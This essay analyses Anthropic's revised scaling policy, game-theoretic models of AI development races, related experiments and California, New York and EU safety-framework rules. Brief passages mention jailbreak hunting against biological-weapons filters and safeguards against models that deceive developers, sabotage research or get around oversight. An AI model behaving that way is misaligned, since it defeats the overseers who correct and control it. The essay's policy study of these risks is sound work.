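To make up for the promises it dropped, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals for its work on security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It says the goals are "not hard commitments" and grades its own progress toward them. It may change them, but says it will try not to make a goal easier simply because it has failed to reach it. The roadmap is meant to push Anthropic's own teams to do safety work that conflicts with commercial priorities.

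Some of the goals have been specific enough to check. In February 2026, Anthropic gave itself until January 1, 2027 to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The method had to match or exceed the combined efforts of everyone in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished on October 6, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological-weapons filters between April and September. The company had earlier met a goal of launching unconventional security research projects and replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

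Not every goal concerns safeguards. In October, Anthropic set a goal of producing a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). It could meet this goal without slowing its own research.

These goals don't depend on competitors, and in that sense they are firmer than the conditional promises. But they describe work the company will do and don't limit how dangerous a model can be when Anthropic releases it. Anthropic doesn't have to delay any model if it misses a goal. The status of some goals is also confusing, because the policy itself lists the same security research and record-keeping as things Anthropic "will" do once AI can automate research. Williams and Freund could not tell whether the company would pause if it failed to keep even its unilateral commitments.

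### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic's promises about competitors are in Appendix A of the policy. Two of its three scenarios concern only "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| | Anthropic in the lead | Competitors with strong safety measures | A competitor with a better safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and no competitor will soon have one | Every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | A competitor's safeguard is significantly better than Anthropic's equivalent, and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost |
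| Evidence required | "Clear evidence" about competitors | "Strong evidence" about all of them | "Strong evidence" about the safeguard |
| Duty | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Make a significant effort to match or exceed the safeguard |
| Delay | Yes, for as long as needed while Anthropic believes its lead is significant | Yes, until Anthropic has caught up on safety | Not necessarily |

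When Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors, it promises to wait while it works on safety, but only until the lead is no longer significant. Suppose it is six months ahead, needs nine months to complete its safety case, and considers a lead of less than two months insignificant. It must wait four months and may then go ahead with five months of safety work unfinished. Anthropic has not defined "significant", so its leaders would choose the cut-off. The duty is also easier to end than to start, because it begins only on clear evidence about every competitor but ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

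Anthropic may be unable to tell when its own models meet the threshold. On November 9, 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not. In its prospectus the next day, the company declared, based on its expectations, that it had met the threshold. Zinner points out that these statements are compatible, since the judgment concerns a single model and the declaration concerns where the company's research is going. But Appendix A covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the declaration could satisfy the first half of the trigger. Anthropic was still evaluating the implications when it filed the prospectus.

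Outside experts had been unsure about earlier models too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data from the company, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If people with that much access can't tell whether Anthropic's models have crossed the threshold, it will be very hard to find clear evidence that no competitor is about to cross it.

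In the scenario about competitors with strong safety measures, Anthropic has a duty to wait only if all developers that have a highly capable model, or will soon have one, have such measures. A careless developer near the front therefore cancels the duty, but one that is years behind does not. When the duty applies, competitors have some power over Anthropic, because by proving that their own models are safe they can oblige it to wait until it has matched them. Anthropic hopes that promises of this kind will prevent an inadvertent "race to the bottom" if other developers also invest in showing that they are careful.

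Only the scenario about a better safeguard applies to models at any level of ability. In that scenario, a competitor's good practice raises Anthropic's standard, whereas OpenAI's competitor clause could let a competitor's bad practice lower OpenAI's. The condition about cost weakens Anthropic's commitment somewhat. For example, if a new monitoring system costs a competitor $10 million but the same protection would cost Anthropic $30 million, Anthropic has no duty to try to match it.

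### Four cases

The scenarios are easier to judge when applied to a single decision. Suppose Anthropic has just finished training a highly capable model, and its staff need six more months to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

If Anthropic has clear evidence that its nearest competitor is at least a year behind, it must delay. The safety case would take less time than that lead, so Anthropic can finish it before going ahead. This is the only case in which the promise has nearly the same effect as the old policy.

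Suppose two competitors have models as capable as Anthropic's, and outside reviewers have confirmed that both can make strong safety arguments. Anthropic has no lead to give up, but it must still delay until its overall protection is as good as theirs. If that takes four months, it can then proceed without waiting for the other two.

Suppose Anthropic is in a close race with two competitors, and one of them has released its model with safeguards that barely work. Neither of Anthropic's duties to delay applies, because it is not in the lead and not all of its competitors can make a strong safety argument. It may still have to try to copy a better safeguard from the more careful competitor, but it can release its own model in the meantime.

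Both competitors have equally capable models, and neither has published enough for Anthropic to judge its safeguards. They may be extremely careful, but Anthropic has no duty to delay because it lacks the strong evidence that would oblige it to match them.

In the two cases without a duty, Anthropic can still choose to pause. It has said so explicitly since version 3.1, from April 2026, and in the current version it says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where none of the scenarios applies. Anthropic described the April change as a clarification, because nothing in version 3.0 had prevented it from pausing. The promise is useful mainly because employees and journalists can ask whether the company seriously considered a pause, but Anthropic could consider one briefly, decide against it and still have kept its word. It would still have to publish its reasons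 for thinking the benefits justified the risks, with the additional disclosures and approvals that apply when it relies on marginal risk.

The most common case is probably that competitors' safety is unknown, because developers reveal so little about unreleased models. Anthropic might then favour caution, but the people making that judgment would be deciding whether their own company had to hold back an expensive new product.

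When several developers make the same promise, it can also leave them all with weak safety measures. Suppose Anthropic and one competitor each promise to match the other's safety measures, but only once the other can make a strong safety argument. If both start with strong measures, each has to keep them up, but if both start with weak ones, neither has to improve, because each is waiting for evidence that the other already has. Such a promise can help maintain a good standard, but a developer must first reach that standard voluntarily. The developers could avoid this problem by promising to adopt the same measures on the same date, provided that every other developer on an agreed list had signed up.

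### The dispute over the rewrite

Williams and Freund reacted negatively to version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably as they studied it. They were mainly concerned that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention, while keeping it would have shown that the company took the danger seriously enough to make a sacrifice. If Anthropic instead reports that the risk is too high but goes ahead anyway, the report would have much less effect. They were less worried than other critics because they had never thought a pause likely and because the old promise already had an exception.

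Williams and Freund defend Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause by comparing it with two alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the promise and actually paused, it would have fallen behind and, in its own view, lost its ability to do safety research. Keeping the promise and later using the exception would have encouraged the company to argue that each release added little risk, even when that was untrue. Williams and Freund prefer dropping the promise openly and offering more transparency in return, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep.

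This is a good argument against keeping the old promise unchanged, but a less persuasive defence of everything that replaced it, because Anthropic did not have to treat every danger alike. Controls against sabotage by its own systems work whatever competitors do. Anthropic could therefore have kept an unconditional promise not to use such systems without adequate controls, and made only its promises about misuse conditional. Controls take time, so keeping this promise could still put Anthropic at a disadvantage to competitors, but it would still protect against sabotage.

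Williams and Freund suggest other promises Anthropic could make alone. It could guarantee a minimum level of staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals, or require the board's approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability. Neither would put it far behind its competitors. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades itself and chooses what to redact. The current policy requires outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. Anthropic replies that few organisations can do this work, but Williams and Freund think it could help to create some by committing to work with them.

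Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that these companies will use the rewrite to justify weakening their own promises without offering more transparency in exchange. This could in turn weaken Anthropic's remaining promises, because if even one leading competitor lowered its standards, Anthropic would no longer have to match the careful ones.

The loss of trust is harder to assess. Some people believed that the old promise was binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. Others still argue that the promise was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. The footnote supports Anthropic's reading, but few readers would have relied on a footnote to interpret a policy whose summary began with a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models. A careful reader might reasonably trust the new promises less as a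 result, even though Anthropic is more candid about their conditions.

The argument resumed in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed nine of Anthropic's actions that he thought contradicted its stated concern for safety. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), one was abandoning the unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Calvin also objected that the separate framework Anthropic uses to comply with the law contained no binding rules on how the company uses models internally.

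According to Mowshowitz, Dario Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. He answered the criticisms by listing things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost, such as supporting regulation when it was unpopular and filtering biological content aggressively. He also argued that a company's good example has far more influence when the company is at the frontier, which is a reason not to promise to fall behind.

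Amodei's list is evidence of how Anthropic behaves, and several of the items were expensive. It is a fair reply to most of Calvin's list, which also mostly covers things the company did, such as signing huge deals for computing power. But it can't replace the commitments that the rewrite dropped, because those were promises about what Anthropic would do in future. A company's past choices are a guide to its future ones while the same people run it under similar pressures. Those pressures were about to change, since Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public that month. Anthropic had still not restored the promise to pause by December 2, 2026, when it listed version 3.4 as its current policy.

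## How beliefs about rivals change a race

Anthropic's conditional promises depend on what its competitors do, but those competitors are also watching Anthropic. A developer can treat a rival's conduct as fixed and choose the best response, or it can expect the rival to react to its choice. A developer facing the same rival can reach opposite decisions depending on which it assumes.

### A game with two developers

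Suppose two developers each decide whether to be careful or to race. The table shows one developer's payoff, in arbitrary units that combine profit with the value of avoiding a disaster.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 8 | 4 |

A developer that is careful alone gets nothing, because the rival takes the market and may cause the disaster anyway. If p is the probability that the rival will be careful, care is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 8p + 4(1 − p). Care pays if

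10p > 8p + 4(1 − p), which means p > 2/3.

A developer that is 60 per cent sure its rival will be careful should therefore race, and one that is 70 per cent sure should be careful too, even if they agree about the technology and its dangers. Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can leave and catch a hare alone.

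If the payoff for racing alone rises from 8 to 12, taking care is the better choice only if 10p is greater than 12p + 4(1 − p), which no probability p satisfies. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, although both developers would still be better off if both took care (10 each) than if both raced (4 each). This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it has the same structure as the earlier example of two companies that both release a model without safeguards.

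These calculations treat p as a fixed fact about the rival. Suppose instead that the rival sees the developer's choice first, and is careful with probability 0.6 if the developer is careful but only 0.2 if the developer races. In the stag hunt, care is then worth 6 and racing 4.8. A developer that treated p as fixed at 0.6 would value racing at 6.4 and so would race. Care can be the better choice even in the prisoner's dilemma, where it would still be worth 6 and racing 5.6. But the rival has to find out the developer's choice in time and have some reason to respond to it.

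### What moves a race from one game to the other

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five factors that help companies cooperate on safety. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time. One factor is trust, which corresponds to p. The others correspond to the four payoffs: large gains when everyone is careful, small losses for a company that is careful alone, small gains for one that races alone, and large losses when everyone races. In the stag hunt above, moving any one of these payoffs two points in the direction that favours cooperation lowers the trust required from 67 to 50 per cent.

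In the prisoner's dilemma, trusting rivals to be careful makes no difference until a company would gain less by racing alone than by being careful along with them. Whether it would gain less depends mainly on the advantage of being first. That advantage may be small if customers switch easily and followers copy quickly, and Askell and colleagues accept that it may not exist at all in AI. It would be enormous if the first company to build a very powerful system could keep everyone else from catching up.

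The danger of a shared catastrophe also affects the payoffs, though theorists disagree about how. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this danger won't stop a race. A catastrophe would hurt every player no matter who caused it, so when a player compares racing with holding back, the harm counts equally against both and cancels out, leaving only the fear of coming second.

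The example shows when this is right. Suppose that if either developer races, both bear an expected cost of 3 from a possible disaster. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes:

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 10 | −3 |
| Race | 9 | 1 |

If the rival races, the developer faces the danger whatever it does, so the danger cancels out of the comparison and racing is better by four points. If the rival is careful, the danger doesn't cancel, because the developer can avoid it by being careful too. The shared danger therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which being careful is the better choice if p, the probability that the rival is careful, is above 80 per cent. The cancellation argument is correct for a developer that already takes it as given that its rival will race.

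Two companies may also disagree about which game they are in. If one developer puts the expected loss from disaster at 3 and the other at 1, the second still expects a payoff of 11 from racing alone and will race whatever it believes about the first. If the first developer knows this, it should race too. The essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom, which is sensible because a single sceptic about risk can be enough to prevent cooperation.

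Public statements by company leaders don't settle which game they are playing. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so," and Amodei said he would also prefer that. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take this to mean that each firm would slow down only if its rivals did. But players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer everyone taking care to everyone racing. It would be more revealing to ask whether Hassabis or Amodei would keep his company paused if it could resume without anyone noticing.

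### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

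For example, a team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.8 scores 0.7. It loses to a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.9, and the world faces a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

Teams also have a level of enmity, e, which measures how much they mind another team's success. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If all n teams know everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ:

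safety of the leading team = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

With maximum enmity, a lead of 0.3 allows the leader a safety level of at most 0.3. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions far enough to overtake. Halving the enmity raises the limit to 0.6, because the runner-up is less willing to risk disaster to win.

If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), again up to 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case in which each team knows only its own. With μ = 2 and maximum enmity, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

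| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, since each team then has a smaller chance of winning and so loses less by making its own AI riskier. The exception is when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely.

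Knowledge is dangerous in this model because a team that learns it is weak will gamble, and a leader that learns its rival is close will cut corners. The teams choose their safety levels once and cannot react to one another, so they can use information to compete but not to check that a rival is being careful. The model therefore doesn't show that AI companies should hide what they are doing.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found a similar effect of the number of firms in a model where firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more firms, each spends a larger share on speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dropping out wouldn't protect a firm from a disaster caused by another firm, so it still has reason to try to win.

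Giving each firm more resources lowers the risk of disaster when AGI arrives if the number of firms is below the critical number, but raises it if the number is above. A government that restricted resources in a race between very few firms could therefore delay AGI but make its arrival more dangerous.

### When rivals can react

Real developers can change their speed from month to month. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that do this while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises when the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can avoid this danger by "pacing", which here means advancing no faster than safety research.

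If the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate levels, there are two stable outcomes, as in the stag hunt: both firms race or both pace themselves. If the danger is high enough, a leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does, so permanent racing by both firms is no longer stable. Faster safety research also favours pacing, because firms that match its speed give up less growth.

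Fudenberg and Koh give an example from the intermediate range, in which a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader's value is 0.3396 per unit of its current profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had never slowed. If the rival slows down too after catching up, the leader's value is about 0.370 by the same formulas. Slowing down therefore loses the leader 1.5 per cent if the rival keeps racing and gains it 7 per cent if the rival joins in, so the leader should slow down if it sees at least about a 17 per cent chance that the rival will join.

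That is far below the two-thirds required in the opening stag hunt, mainly because the leader risks little. Its lead is small, it sees at once whether the rival has joined, and it can start racing again. A developer that doubts its rivals might therefore do better to offer a short slowdown it can reverse than to wait until it is confident enough for a long one.

### What a conditional promise can achieve

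In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains nothing by promising to be careful whatever its rival does, because the rival would then prefer to race alone and get 12. If the developer instead promises to be careful if it finds that the rival is, and to race otherwise, the rival gets 10 for care and 4 for racing. The promise therefore changes what the rival does, since care is now its better choice.

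But the rival must believe the promise. Once the rival is being careful, the developer could get 12 points by breaking its word, so the promise is credible only if the developer expects a penalty of more than two points from customers, regulators or future partners.

Even a sincere promise can fail if the developer doubts the rival's safety. Suppose the developer recognises a careful rival with probability d and races whenever it is unsure. The rival then expects a payoff of 10d from being careful and 4 from racing, so it does better by being careful only if d is above 40 per cent. If the developer also mistakes a racing rival for a careful one a fifth of the time, the rival's expected payoff from racing rises to 5.6, and d must exceed 56 per cent.

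With a stricter standard of evidence, a developer is less likely to mistake a racer for a careful rival, but more likely to overlook rivals that are careful. If it recognises only 30 per cent of careful rivals, they have no incentive to be careful, even if no racer ever passes. The problem grows with the number of competitors. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors, for example, requires strong evidence about all of them. If a developer has an 80 per cent chance of recognising each of three careful rivals, such a promise takes effect only about half the time.

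When firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model could hide new capabilities until deployment, longer delays before a rival found out made pacing harder to sustain at intermediate levels of danger, because a firm that cheated could build a lasting lead in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to internal research could shorten the delay.

*Racing to Ruin*, which came out two months earlier, adds the possibility that a rival will never stop. In its model, stopping is permanent, and the other firm learns of it only after a delay. In one example, racing for ever makes disaster certain and the delay averages two units of time. Both firms always race if each puts the chance that the other is willing to stop below about 9 per cent. Between 9 and 17 per cent, they may either stop together or race for ever. If each puts the chance at 50 per cent, the probability that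 two willing firms never stop is at most about 4 per cent.

Those thresholds are low because racing is so dangerous in the example. More surprisingly, faster news can prevent cooperation. When a firm will soon learn whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for proof, so both firms wait and neither stops. With trust at about 8 per cent, shortening the average delay to below 2.3 units makes the agreement to stop together fail. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6 units. Better monitoring therefore works best alongside an agreement about who moves when.

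### Experiments with people and language models

People's behaviour doesn't always match the assumptions in these models. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online, paired them as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in every round, 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one.

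The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, it had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, so the average length was nine rounds. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. But a winner could lose everything, with a probability that rose with its share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

Players who picked one policy and kept to it would have earned these average totals:

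| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe alone | Both Unsafe | Safe alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

On this simple comparison, the 60 per cent group was playing a stag hunt in which Safe was the better choice if the rival was at least 68 per cent likely to choose it. In the 90 per cent group, the rival needed to be only 3 per cent likely to choose Safe. The temptation to cheat was stronger than the table suggests, because a single Unsafe move could win the whole prize at a fraction of the maximum risk, but the 90 per cent group still had a much better reason to be careful.

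Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that this group would choose Safe more often, but they found no significant difference between the two groups. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

The rival's last move did predict participants' choices. In a level race, if a participant had just played Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe next were almost twice as high when the rival had just played Unsafe. The effect of being a step ahead was less clear. It lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter when both players had just played Safe, but this was barely statistically significant, and the effect disappeared or reversed for participants who had just played Unsafe.

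Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses in advance, and they warn that the analyses don't prove cause and effect. The danger in their game also fell only on the company that took the risk, so the results can't show how people would respond to a shared catastrophe. Still, the results are some evidence that people in a race respond more to each other than to the stated level of risk. If so, a rival's conduct is less fixed than many developers assume.

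In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent. Each model's players behaved much more alike than people did.

In races with three to five companies, adding competitors did not steadily increase Unsafe play, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues' model might suggest. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, but the pattern reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as very tolerant of risk.

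These simulations are weak evidence of how AI companies would behave. Pham and colleagues found that a small Qwen model recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. Retelling the same game as a different story could raise the model's share of Unsafe choices from zero to about a third. A government or company that used language models to rehearse a race would first need to check that the models could follow it.

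### Does a lone pause help the least careful developer?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because it expected less careful developers to take the lead if it stopped alone. That would happen only if the pause lasted longer than Anthropic's lead and the developer that overtook it was less careful and unwilling to slow down in response.

The claim is wrong about short pauses by a clear leader. A leader six months ahead can pause for four months and still be in front. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a leader can be more careful the further ahead it is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence, also distinguishes between a front-runner that can pause from a position of strength and a laggard that is tempted to cut corners.

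The better argument against a short pause is that a leader can use its lead only once. If a developer with a six-month lead pauses for four months now, it will have only two months left when its models may be more dangerous. This is a reason to time a pause carefully, but it doesn't justify never pausing.

If the pause lasts nine months, the rival takes the lead after six. Even then, the world's most advanced models will not have improved during those six months, which may be worth something. Suppose the next generation carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster if the original leader builds it and 15 per cent if the rival does. If nothing else changes, the pause raises the risk. But if the leader uses the time to develop and publish safety methods that cut the rival's risk by a third, the risk returns to 10 per cent, and a larger cut would make the pause worthwhile. The argument against pausing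 is therefore weakest when safety research spreads easily and rivals use it.

Askell and colleagues point out that a follower can benefit from the front-runner's research without paying for it. This helps the follower catch up, but once it takes the lead, it has nobody to copy. If it then advances at half its former speed, three months in the lead give it only as much progress as six weeks at the old pace. A pause by the front-runner is therefore more likely to backfire when the rival makes most of its own discoveries, because the rival would slow down less after taking the lead.

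The number of rivals matters because the least cooperative one can undo the restraint of the others. If a leader pauses and each rival has an independent 80 per cent chance of following, the chance that all of them follow is 80 per cent with one rival but about 33 per cent with five.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model predicts the opposite response from rivals. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, if one firm can convincingly commit to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. This directly challenges the idea that one company's restraint is useless. But the firm stays in the race, so the result supports slowing down better than stopping completely. Competitors must also believe the commitment, and a developer that can rewrite its own policy will find it hard to convince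 them.

### Can talk of a race cause one?

If a developer's decisions depend on what it expects its rivals to do, claims about those rivals can change what it does. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warns about the rhetoric of an AI race as well as the danger that an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners.

The stag hunt shows how calling a race inevitable could cause one. Suppose two developers each think there is a 75 per cent chance that the other will be careful, and this is enough for both to be careful. Then executives and politicians repeat that a race is inevitable, and each developer's confidence falls to 60 per cent, which is too low. Both now race, and the prediction comes true, although it would have been false if nobody had made it. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same talk would not change the outcome, because both would have raced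 anyway.

Talk can also change the payoffs. If politicians believe that their country must win a race, they may subsidise the fastest companies or drop rules that would have slowed them down. This raises the payoff from racing alone, which can turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance is then not enough, because a company that fully trusted its rivals to be careful would still do better by racing.

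Ó hÉigeartaigh's later work concerns this political route. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, describes technology companies promoting the story of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, for instance, argued in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". This is good evidence that companies used race talk to influence policy, but weaker evidence that the talk made anyone race, since the same companies had strong commercial reasons to hurry anyway.

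*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the related argument that racing increases the chance that an opponent will race. This fits Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, in which participants tended to answer Unsafe moves with Unsafe moves of their own. But the experiment did not vary what participants heard about their rivals beforehand. A direct test of the effect of beliefs would tell some pairs that most earlier players had raced and others that most had been careful, and then compare their first moves.

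Even if race talk is partly self-fulfilling, companies shouldn't pretend to trust each other. In the stag hunt, a developer whose rival has only a 30 per cent chance of being careful can expect a payoff of 3 from care and 5.2 from racing, so acting on false optimism would lower its expected payoff by 2.2. It can be honest about its doubts and still say what would change its mind. Saying "Our competitors won't slow down" gives those competitors a reason to expect racing. A developer with the same doubt could instead say "We would slow down if they did, and this is how they could check", which gives them a reason to be careful.

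## Regulation as a constraint and as a goal

A developer's promise to be careful can change what its competitors do only if they believe it, and a law that punishes broken promises can make it more believable. California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules about safety frameworks. Developers treat these rules as given in the documents they write to comply with them, but in essays and policy proposals the same companies treat the law as changeable and ask for rules that would bind every frontier developer.

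### What the law requires of a framework

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million the year before to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes their approach to ten subjects. These include capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight.

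The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be. A developer may also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it breaks its own framework, the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, amended in March 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amended act copies most of California's law, including the requirement that developers follow their own frameworks. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines for failing to report or for giving inaccurate information start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for later violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial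 Services can write further rules, a power California's agency largely lacks.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act, specifies in more detail what a framework should contain. Developers that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* must define measurable tiers of risk, say which safeguards each tier requires, and estimate when their models will pass the next one. They may develop, sell or use a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable, with a margin for error. Each company still defines "acceptable" for itself, but it must justify its definition and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework.

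### The compliance documents

Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It published a Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, and said its *Responsible Scaling Policy* would remain voluntary. Anthropic argued that the law would stop companies from abandoning their safety practices "quietly" as models improved or competition intensified.

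Two months later, Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its voluntary policy. SB 53 would probably have allowed this even if the promise had been in the compliance framework, because Anthropic published the new version and gave its reasons. The law makes it harder to drop a commitment in secret, but a company willing to accept criticism can still drop one openly.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to satisfy both California's law and the EU Code. The framework has a category for harmful manipulation, which is absent from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, because the Code lists manipulation among the risks that every signatory must assess. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and gives no tiers for it in the public version, although the Code requires measurable tiers for every risk on that list. The AI Office may have a fuller version.

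The compliance document omits the strictest rule in the *Preparedness Framework*, which is to halt development at the Critical level. Both documents describe a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems without human help. The *Preparedness Framework* classifies this model as Critical, which triggers the halt. In the compliance document it is Tier 3, where OpenAI does not explicitly commit to a halt and says only that it may approve further development when the remaining risk is acceptable. If OpenAI kept training a Tier 3 model, it might therefore break its own policy without breaking the framework that California enforces.

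Voluntary policies can still have legal consequences, however. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including statements outside the compliance framework. A company that advertised a halt it never intended to make could be liable. But the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, which would protect a company that sincerely changed its mind.

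### How the wording decides what the state can enforce

The first public dispute over these duties came within six weeks. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity. The watchdog read the *Preparedness Framework* as requiring special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages research, and said OpenAI had released the model without them.

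OpenAI said this reading was wrong but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that OpenAI said it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model could also act on its own over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to assess. Before 2026, an unwritten condition like this would have affected only the company's reputation, but under SB 53 it could determine whether the state has a case.

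The invented promises below show how much depends on the wording.

| Promise in a compliance framework | What the Attorney General would probably have to show |
|---|---|
| "We will not release a Tier 3 model until outside testers approve its safeguards." | The company released the model without approval |
| "We will apply safeguards appropriate to the risk." | The safeguards were so weak that the company could not reasonably have called them appropriate |
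| "We will delay a model if we have clear evidence that no competitor is close." | The company had that evidence and went ahead anyway |
| "We aim to have outside testing in place by January." | The company never tried, since missing a goal doesn't break a promise to aim for it |

The promise about competitors resembles Anthropic's promise for when it is in the lead, and a company could comply with it for years without having to delay anything. The Attorney General would need the company's internal assessments of its competitors to prove a violation.

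This gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove precise promises from the compliance framework. When Anthropic completed a round of tests three days late under its early policy, it only had to admit the mistake. Under a compliance framework, the same delay could be a violation, while a company that had promised only "timely" testing would be safe. The EU Code reduces this problem by requiring every signatory to include some specific content.

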